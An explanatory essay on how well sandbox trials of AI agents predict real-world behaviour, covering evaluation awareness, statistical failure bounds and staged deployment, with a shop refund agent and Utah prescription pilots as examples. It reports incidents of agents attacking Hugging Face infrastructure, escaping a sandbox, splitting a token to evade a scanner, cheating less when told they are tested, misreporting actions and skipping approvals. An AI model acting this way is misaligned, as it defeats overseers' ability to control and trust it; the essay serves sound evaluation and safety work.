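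METR recommended that developers test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and improve monitoring, security and disclosure. It did not conclude that they should stop testing. A developer that cancels its trials still has the model and may still be training it. The warnings in May came from training runs, so cancelling ExploitGym would not have removed the behaviour. If METR is right, though, developers cannot treat everything before release as safe.

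A company that rents a finished model can avoid the risk of trials by skipping them. Any trials it does run should be much less dangerous, since it has no reason to turn off the safeguards or give its agents hacking tasks. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

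The shop can't dismiss the risk altogether, because the first attempts in May came from a spreadsheet and a missing file. If testers forget to add an order to the imitation database, refunding that order is also impossible. The shop should check that the agent can complete every request and accept "I can't find this order" as a correct answer when the order isn't there.

The incidents do not show that trials cause more harm overall than everyday use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 incidents of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from tests, fabricated results and actions that users did not want. Comparing trials with everyday use would also require knowing how many runs took place in each and how thoroughly anyone had searched them for misbehaviour.

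Defenders of trials reply that it is better to discover dangerous behaviour in a contained test than in public use. UK AISI presents its own incident this way, as behaviour that a controlled evaluation revealed before wider deployment. But this argument depends on containment, and in July the agents' actions weren't contained. With the safeguards off, those actions affected the maintainer and Hugging Face's engineers, who were as much members of the public as any customer.

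Later research supports the reply better. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in simulations. In September UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Evaluators learned something important about a new model without any stranger having to turn down malicious code, though they knew what to look for partly because of the July incident. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the attack's investigators, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The attack may well prove that valuable, but now that simulations can reveal similar behaviour, this doesn't justify repeating the conditions that allowed it.

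A contained trial can be too short to reveal the worst behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff make wider use of agents based on Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, because long runs with network access were hard to test in a day. If the shop plans to let its refund agent work unattended for a week, an overnight trial leaves most of that week untested.

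## Whether sandbox results hold in real use

Carry-over is the degree to which sandbox results hold in real use. A trial that is too short reduces carry-over, but length isn't the only problem. An agent can work without mistakes in the sandbox for a week and then do worse with real customers, or fail the trial and then do well with them.

### What a pass is supposed to mean

Suppose the refund agent decides all 2,000 made-up requests correctly. The shop would like to conclude that the agent can judge real requests just as well, that it will follow the refund rules when the money is real, and that it is safe to let it pay refunds. These are separate claims about ability, behaviour and safe use. The agent may be able to apply the £40 limit correctly but still exceed it when a customer pleads. Even if it nearly always follows the rules, it may be unsafe to use if its rare mistakes are £3,000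 payments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers have to read what the agent did, because a pass or fail alone can't settle any of these claims. One coding agent may fail a task through a small syntax error and another by deleting a branch of the project, yet both score zero. In some of the tests they reviewed, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which an error rate would count the same as a misspelt name. For rare, dangerous actions such as deleting a database, they advise a search designed to miss as few cases as possible, since staff can easily check a handful of flagged runs by hand.

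### False reassurance and false alarm

Sandbox results can overstate how well an agent will perform in real use. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that if testers can specify a task precisely enough to score it automatically, developers can also train a model to do well on it, whether or not the model gains the general skill. Kirgis and colleagues also list cases in which agents found the solutions to cyber challenges in blog posts. Automatic checks also miss qualities that people care about. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

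Sandbox results can also understate an agent's abilities. An agent that could do the job may fail because of a CAPTCHA or a missing tool, or be marked as failing because of a scoring mistake. A scoring bug in one set of tests made Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was.

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger error when they read the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline service desk. Its strictest score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered the best agents' results on that score by nearly 50%, which understated their ability. The score also overstated the agents' safety, because it didn't show failures in the logs that would probably be catastrophic in real use.

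Behaviour in a trial can also look worse than it would in real use. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes cheating in a cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. That cheating may be an example, though in AISI's July incident some agents went beyond the task even when their instructions were complete.

False reassurance costs customers money, while a false alarm leaves the shop paying staff for work the agent could do. After several false alarms, people may also ignore the testers' next warning.

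### Research tests and paid work

In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test agents' ability to do work that businesses need done. They spent about a month with each of seven companies, turning loosely worded requests into 94 automatically scored tasks while deliberately keeping the ambiguity. In one task, the agent must choose six internship candidates from 24 CVs. Some criteria are clear, such as a previous internship of more than three months, and others are vague, such as a passion for new technology. The score depends on how well the agent's choices match the people the company interviewed.

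The best combination, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. Results by field ranged from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research. Lu and colleagues see a substantial gap between research tests and production, which may exist, but the scores don't measure it because the agents didn't also attempt research-style versions of the same tasks. Production tasks may be harder. Opus 4.6 also judged some of the answers, including its own, which could have raised its score. The models are several releases old, so current models would score higher.

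The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, 11 points lower, so the prompts, tools and stopping rules in the product around the model made a large difference. If the shop tests its refund agent in one product and deploys it in another, it hasn't tested the system it deploys. Many companies might not notice the difference. In a survey of 27 companies with AI products, 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

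Kapoor and colleagues propose testing some abilities with what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task in a real setting, usually only once. People help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, then study the logs closely. For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store.

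The agent succeeded, so its ability carried over to a real platform, but it needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where some credentials were stored. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also gave Apple a phone number it had invented for the review process. An ordinary coding test would not have revealed the cost of checking or the false phone number.

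One success shows that an agent can complete a task, but not how often it would. Nobody can repeat the trial exactly, because websites change. Kapoor and colleagues accept both limits and present the method as an addition to ordinary tests. The method also involves outsiders, which is hard to justify when nobody supervises the agent. The researchers recommend dry runs and real-time monitoring, and a business should also have a person approve anything the agent submits.

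### The same commands in simulation and on real devices

The most direct way to measure whether sandbox results carry over to real use is to run the same scenario in both settings and compare the results. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with smart-home devices. The researchers ran commands such as "turn off the lamp" in the SimuHome simulator and on physical devices in a real home, and applied the same check to both.

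They filmed the real lamp as well, because home software can report that a lamp is off while it is still lit. The camera's evidence counted only if the camera had first shown a clear difference in brightness between on and off. Otherwise the researchers recorded the result as missing, so poor evidence could never pass for agreement. The main quantity they wanted was the false clearance risk:

false clearance risk = P(fails on the real device | passed in simulation)

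All 240 trials with lights passed in simulation. On the real lights, the result depended on what the researchers checked and when.

| Check on the real light | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| State when the command returned as complete | 240 |
| State reported by the software at a set time after the command | 20 |
| Light on camera at a set time after the command | 42 |
| Light after it had settled | 0 |

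For the same 240 commands, the false clearance risk ranged from zero to 100%, and was 17.5% on camera. The failures on camera lasted less than a second. In checks up to a quarter of a second after the command, only switch-off commands failed.

A short delay matters if an agent acts on the first answer it gets. Suppose a shop's refund agent sends a payment, the payment service times out, and the agent immediately checks whether the payment went through. The service hasn't updated its records yet, so the agent sees no payment and pays again. A replica that updates instantly would never cause this error, so the shop's replica should copy the real service's delays as well as its replies.

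#### Predicting the failures

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which simulated passes would fail. They used nine earlier sessions, with 1,070 pairs of simulated and real results, to estimate a failure rate for each combination of check, command and device arrangement. If k of n simulated passes failed in reality, the estimate was

r = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

The added ½ and 1 keep a small sample from producing a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers fixed the estimates, then applied them to a door sensor controlling a lamp, an arrangement they had never measured with physical devices. In this part, the passes came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

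The researchers ran 36 trials in three sessions, then 96 more in another eight. On camera, 7 of the first 36 trials failed, as did 31 of the next 96. None failed once the lamp had settled. They graded each forecast with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | First three sessions | Next eight sessions |
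|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (1% risk of failure) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rates by device arrangement and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| SimVerity's estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Detailed record of each device's past timings | 0.164 | 0.034 |

SimVerity forecast better than the rates for each arrangement and delay in all eleven sessions, and trusting the sandbox pass was the worst forecast in both groups. But the record of past timings beat SimVerity in seven of the last eight sessions, when curtains kept the room's light steady. Zhan and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that memorised timings work best while conditions stay the same and that their method works better when conditions change.

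Eleven wins out of eleven is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the sessions took place in one home, the last eight on a single day, and six of those eight produced identical results. The study shows that, at least for one set of devices, a modest number of real measurements is enough to predict some of the cases where sandbox results don't hold in real use.

A second simulator never disagreed with SimuHome on any case that both could judge, and it missed the same kinds of failure. Agreement between two sandboxes provides little extra assurance if both leave out the same feature of the world. At two other sites, an office and another home, no case that passed in simulation failed on the real devices, whether judged by the state the software reported or by the settled result. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to devices there that report a new state only after confirming it.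 So whether simulated results held on real devices depended on a detail that the simulators didn't include.

Most of these trials used fixed lists of commands. In 32 trials where an agent chose its own actions, the pattern was the same, with 12 failures on camera and none after the light had settled. But switching a lamp is a short task, and the study doesn't show how an agent behaves over hours of unsupervised work.

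### More realistic trials and different misbehaviour

To learn how an agent will behave in real use, testers need to put it in similar situations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far one widely used method falls short of this. The method uses Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and writes the replies from all of that model's tools. The test is safe because it involves no real system, but its realism depends on how well the auditor improvises.

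Researchers took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor re-create the rest. They then showed both versions to a copy of the tested model and asked which looked more like real use. If the versions had been indistinguishable, the model would have chosen the re-creation half the time. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose it less than 20% of the time, even with the better of two improvements. The tasks were ordinary and identical in both versions, so the models must have distinguished them by something other than the task.

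In one of the improvements, the auditor drafts several versions of each move, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the one most like real use. Across 149 audits on many subjects, this raised the share of wins from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8. The other improvement runs the tested model inside a real agent product, with that product's prompts and tools. The two together did better than either alone on coding audits written for the study, but not on the 50 re-creations.

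These figures probably exaggerate how often a model would spot a fake unprompted, since picking the fake out of a pair is easier. Models also made all the realism judgements, and nobody compared them with human judgements.

Making the audits more realistic also changed which misbehaviour appeared. In the cruder audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no one to turn to. The realistic audits didn't produce that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised concerns through normal channels instead.

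Sonnet 4.6 looked worse under realistic conditions. It had refused openly harmful requests, but it went along with harm that developed gradually during routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. On long jobs, Opus 4.8 reported actions it hadn't taken and skipped approval steps. If the realistic audits are more accurate, a company that ran only the crude ones would have worried too much about GPT-5.5 and too little about Sonnet 4.6.

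Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite work on Google's Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, who found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. This could mean that earlier tests overstated the risk, or that tests with fewer nudges are less likely to detect it.

As the auditor made its scenarios more natural, it drifted from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing for longer audits instead, they found more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic scenarios. The shop should therefore keep its batch of obviously hostile messages and add some in which a polite, regular customer asks for slightly larger exceptions over several days.

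### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than it would in real use, the trial gives false reassurance. A model may also act more recklessly than it would in real use because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A model with a score of 0.89, given one random transcript of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family.

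Measurements of how well models recognise tests depend on seemingly minor choices, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Questions that bring out this ability in one model can leave another near chance. Which model produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

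#### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain that this count is only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. They cite UK AISI's tests of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An assessor who saw only the remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

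Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether tools that read a model's internal activity could detect when it recognises a test without saying so. To have a known answer to compare with, they trained an open model to add a "§" sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of tools they tried could reliably tell the runs with the sign from those without it. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues. An agent may therefore have recognised a trial as a test even if its log never mentions testing.

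#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models' remarks about testing affect their behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report that one research group added and removed such remarks in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Another group found that similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model may be good at one and poor at another. This may partly explain the mixed results.

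Newer models may be more likely to behave differently when told they are being tested. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an experiment with a coding task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

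This result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. But if the effect is real, a trial that Fable 5.2 recognises as a trial could understate the model's cheating by a factor of about five.

Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2 is consistent with this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. In 43% of audit transcripts, the score meant that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

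cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of which way the choices changed, or by how much. An assessor needs both to correct a trial's results. Donnelly and colleagues' experiment is another reason for caution with the 43%, though they used a much smaller model and not the same investigation process. At least one outside evaluator has already refused to draw conclusions from such tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how it declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

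The shop can't read its rented model's internal activity, but it can remove obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User 14" and orders that all cost exactly £20. It can also run the same requests with and without a sentence telling the agent that this is a test. If the agent follows the rules more closely with the sentence, the shop shouldn't trust the trial's error rate. If the agent behaves the same way, the result is only mildly reassuring, because it may have recognised the test both times.

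### OpenAI's long-running model

Restricted use can reveal failures that tests miss, as it did with the long-running model that led OpenAI to build its whole-run monitor. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, during limited, monitored use by staff, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations, designed for shorter tasks, had not captured.

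In one example, OpenAI internally evaluated a model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the submission.

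Earlier models had a clean record partly because they gave up at the same barrier, and that record had made the sandbox look secure. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it and used its method in their own entries.

A scanner detected a login token and at first kept the model from reaching other systems' private solutions. To get past the scanner, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model openly stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

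After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and gave users better tools to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That would be good evidence that test results hold in real use, but the company gives no numbers.

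OpenAI restored limited access after its small set of replays, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards.

OpenAI was judging its own work. It chose which cases to replay, decided how severe each remaining failure was, and benefited from getting the model back into use. One failure it rated low-severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. A replay also covers only failures that somebody has already found.

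Several weeks without a known incident are also weak evidence, because an incident can go unnoticed. OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face attack for a week, and it published its account on the same day that it traced the attack to its own agents.

The case supports pairing sandboxed trials with restricted deployment. Staff found the problems while few people had access to the model, and could withdraw it before more people got it. But restricted deployment exposed the company's real systems to the model before anyone knew what it would do, so sandboxed trials are still needed.

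### Tests built from production data

A developer can build a test from ordinary use instead of waiting for failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders count how often it misbehaves, and the researchers use that rate to forecast misbehavior after release. Once the model is released, they apply the same graders to real conversations to check the forecast.

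OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after release, the simulation method had usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. On the kinds of disallowed content where the method could be compared with OpenAI's older tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, it was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. Its forecasts of the rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

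Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 was forecast to show 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For that model, the method was also no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It beat that assumption mainly when rates changed. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

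Tests built this way are also hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent use the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the agent's tools. This simulator can consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only versions of network services.

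OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 runs of agents that its staff had used. A model comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues' re-creations were much less convincing. The models and comparisons differ, but one likely reason is that OpenAI kept the real conversation and simulated only the last part, while the auditor had to invent almost everything after the first message.

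The method can't find rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect these experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only the next reply, so it can miss problems that develop as a user and an agent respond to each other. And past conversations don't show what people will ask of an agent with new powers.

### When carry-over is best supported

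The evidence is strongest when the trial uses the same complete system as real use, including the model, agent product, tools and settings. When Zhan and colleagues changed only the model and the service that ran it, the share of the agent's actions that matched the planned scenario rose to 100%, from between 52% and 88%. They couldn't tell which change was responsible. The shop should therefore treat a new model, or a new way of running the model, as a new agent.

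Recent, real inputs also help sandbox results hold in real use. When Williams and colleagues built their test from public chats collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The older chats were still useful, which helps outside assessors who can't see a company's records. But old requests are a less reliable guide when what users ask for changes over time.

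The shop can also measure carry-over directly, because its everyday agent already drafts decisions on real requests. It can give the sandboxed agent copies of those requests, with names and card numbers replaced, and compare the results. Suppose the sandboxed agent gets 980 out of 1,000 right, and the everyday agent got 49 of those 980 wrong. The false clearance risk is then 49/980, or 5%. Someone has to judge the everyday drafts carefully, since an employee who approves them by habit would leave errors uncounted. The comparison covers only the refund decision, because the everyday agent can't pay anyone.

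Sandbox trials are a better guide to common failures in real use than to rare ones. If the true error rate were 0.15%, a trial of 2,000 requests would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors (0.9985²⁰⁰⁰). A perfect result therefore doesn't rule out that rate, which would mean about three errors a week at 300 requests a day. That may be acceptable for £15 refunds but wouldn't be for £3,000 payments. A larger trial helps only if the made-up requests include whatever causes the error.

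Evidence is weakest for long, unsupervised runs in which the agent has powers it has never had in real use. Zhan and colleagues compared matched runs, but only of short commands to household devices. OpenAI's forecasts covered single replies, and its long-running model failed in ways that tests of shorter work hadn't captured. None of these studies matched long runs in a sandbox with the same runs in real use. An organisation that gives an agent such work can't rely on the trial alone, and will learn some of how the agent behaves only once it is working with real systems.

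## Moving an agent from trial to real use

A trial can't reveal every failure, so the organisation should move an agent into real use in steps and limit the possible loss at each step to what it can bear.

1. Before the trial, staff write down what counts as a pass.
2. After a pass, the agent handles real tasks alongside people, but its decisions have no effect.
3. The agent acts alone on a small share of real tasks, up to a fixed cap.
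4. Staff raise the cap in stages, each with its own pass mark.
5. Before the agent acts on its first real task, staff fix the conditions for demotion.

### Setting the pass mark

People who set a pass mark after seeing the results tend to choose one that the agent has already met. Utah, which lets companies test AI that handles prescriptions, has taken two approaches to this problem. For Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. For Doctronic, whose AI renews a wider range of medicines, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass marks. Legion's terms are better because nobody can later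 decide that 95% was good enough.

Even with a numerical pass mark, an AI can pass or fail by luck. A mark of more than 98% agreement with physicians on 250 requests allows up to four disagreements. An AI whose true rate of agreement was 97% would still pass about one time in eight, and one whose true rate was 98.5% would fail nearly a third of the time. Testing on more requests would make both errors less likely, so the pass criteria should specify the size of the trial.

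The online shop wants its agent to pay refunds under £40, so it extends the trial to 3,000 made-up requests. To pass, the agent must make no serious errors, which the shop defines as paying the wrong person or paying the same order twice. It can make up to 30 minor errors, such as sending a customer a confusing message. A run with an unclear outcome counts as a serious error until somebody has read the log.

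The shop also needs a rule for repeating the trial. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. If it got five attempts with no fixes in between, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 20%. So the shop repeats the trial only after a fix, and earlier runs don't count.

Staff may have good reasons to change the criteria partway through. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, requires all parties to sign any change to the company's testing and safety plan (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A shop can do the same with one page and two signatures, so that an assessor can see who changed the criteria and when.

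### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, and no run affects another. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the agent would get through all n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, so 3/n is not an estimate of it.

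After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the refund agent's failure rate is 0.1%. That bound applies only to the sandbox. Failures may be more common in real use, where one of OpenAI's forecasts proved too low by a factor of 21. If the shop assumes that real use could be five times worse, its bound becomes 0.5%. At that rate, a shop that gives the agent 200 tasks a day could have up to one failure a day, and a large retailer with 10,000 tasks could have up to 50. The retailer may therefore need a much longer trial or a lower cap, even with the same agent and the same evidence.

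A trial with a few failures also gives a bound, though a higher one.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bound after 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% |

Legion's AI could therefore pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 even if its true disagreement rate were as high as 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 would also be a pass, and the true rate could then be as high as about 1.6%.

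Establishing a very low failure rate takes an enormous trial. A shop would need 300,000 runs without a failure to show a rate below one in 100,000, so for payments of £3,000 it is cheaper to keep the employee.

### When the bound is too optimistic

Short trials miss even common behaviour. In the UK AISI incident, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If all runs were alike and independent, a ten-run trial would miss such behaviour about 42.5% of the time:

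(1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.425

It would take 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But the rate differed between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten cases, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 runs. At those rates, a ten-run trial would miss the behaviour about 10% of the time with Mythos 5 and 75% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found messages that earlier ones had left.

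#### Dependent runs

The shop's runs can depend on one another even if the agents never communicate. Suppose its testers wrote 100 basic requests and made 30 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 29 correctly too. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that such a trial is worth is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

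where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 770, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. If all versions of a request always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1, the runs are worth only 100, and the bound is 3%.

Even a large total number of tests can also include very few of each kind of task. Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach the pharmacy. Its AI covers nearly 200 medicines, so this averages little more than one patient per medicine. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a stricter count, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each group. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% for each group. The shop should count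 refunds for lost parcels and damaged goods separately if it plans to rely on the agent for both.

#### Undetected errors

The bound covers only failures that somebody notices. If reviewers catch a share d of the failures, a clean record gives

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If the shop's monitor caught all 30 faults planted to test it, d is probably at least 0.9, and the bound after 3,000 runs rises only to 0.11%. If reviewers caught as few errors as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands (13.6%), the bound would rise to about 0.7%. Approving a prompt is a different job from grading a log, but the shop won't know which figure is closer to its own rate unless it measures d.

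Planting faults works less well when experts disagree about the right answer. In Doctronic's early data, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This is encouraging, but it also means a physician's approval doesn't prove a renewal was right. Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements in the first five months of results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state has begun an independent review.

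#### Model updates

Since the shop treats a new model as a new agent, an update restarts the count. If the provider updates the model after 2,500 of the 3,000 runs, only the last 500 are direct evidence about the new version, and the bound is 0.6%. The older runs are still relevant if the update was minor, but the shop can't reliably tell how relevant. It should fix the model version in its contract if possible, and otherwise ask for notice of changes.

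### Working alongside staff

After the sandbox trial, the shop sends every real refund request to both the agent and an employee. The employee decides without seeing the agent's answer. The software logs the agent's decision and discards its payment instruction, so nothing from the agent reaches the customer or the bank. A second employee settles each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent.

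In the first stage of Doctronic's pilot in Utah, physicians review the AI's decision before the pharmacy receives it. This protects patients, but a physician who sees a recommendation first may go along with it, so the agreement rate probably makes the AI look more accurate than it is. The shop can avoid this by hiding the agent's draft from the employee, which adds little work because an employee already decides every refund.

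If the agent makes no serious error on 1,000 real requests, the bound is 0.3%. This is higher than the sandbox bound of 0.1%, but the shop no longer has to guess how much worse the agent's decisions are on real requests. At 300 requests a day, the shop would reach 1,000 in less than four days, which is too short a trial. It should also wait for a busy weekend, and ideally a sale, when customers make requests that don't come up on quiet days.

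This step can't test what happens after the agent acts. Because the software discards the agent's payments, nobody receives a refund to reply to, and the payment service has no payment to time out on. Testing these outcomes eventually requires letting the agent make real payments.

### A capped share of real tasks

The shop begins with its £500 daily limit, which allows about 25 refunds averaging £20. An employee checks every payment the next morning. If the agent's real error rate were 0.5%, it would make a mistake about once every eight days, and each mistake would cost less than £40.

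The cap slows learning about the agent's error rate and doesn't lower that rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, it takes about 600 refunds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That is 24 days at 25 refunds a day, or three days at 200. A business under pressure will want the higher cap, but if the error rate were 5%, the agent would make about 30 wrong payments in those three days.

The software should pick the agent's share at random from all refund requests under £40. If employees choose which requests to hand over, they will probably pick the easy ones, and a clean record will cover only those.

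| Stage | What the agent may do | Tasks before the next stage | Bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Pay made-up refunds without approval | 3,000 | 0.1%, in the sandbox |
| Alongside staff | Decide real requests, with no effect | 1,000 | 0.3%, for decisions only |
| Capped share | Pay about 25 real refunds a day | 600 | 0.5% |
| Wider use | Pay up to 200 a day, with a higher daily limit | 3,000 before staff check only a sample | 0.1% |

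The bound rises in the middle of the table because it rests on fewer tasks there, though those tasks are better evidence about real use. By the end, the bound is back to 0.1%, as it was after the sandbox trial, but now it applies to real payments. The shop got there without ever risking more than a day's refund limit before somebody checked.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot is open to adults who sign up through an app and covers only treatments applied to the skin. The AI picks from preapproved options based on photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information. It doesn't treat severe acne.

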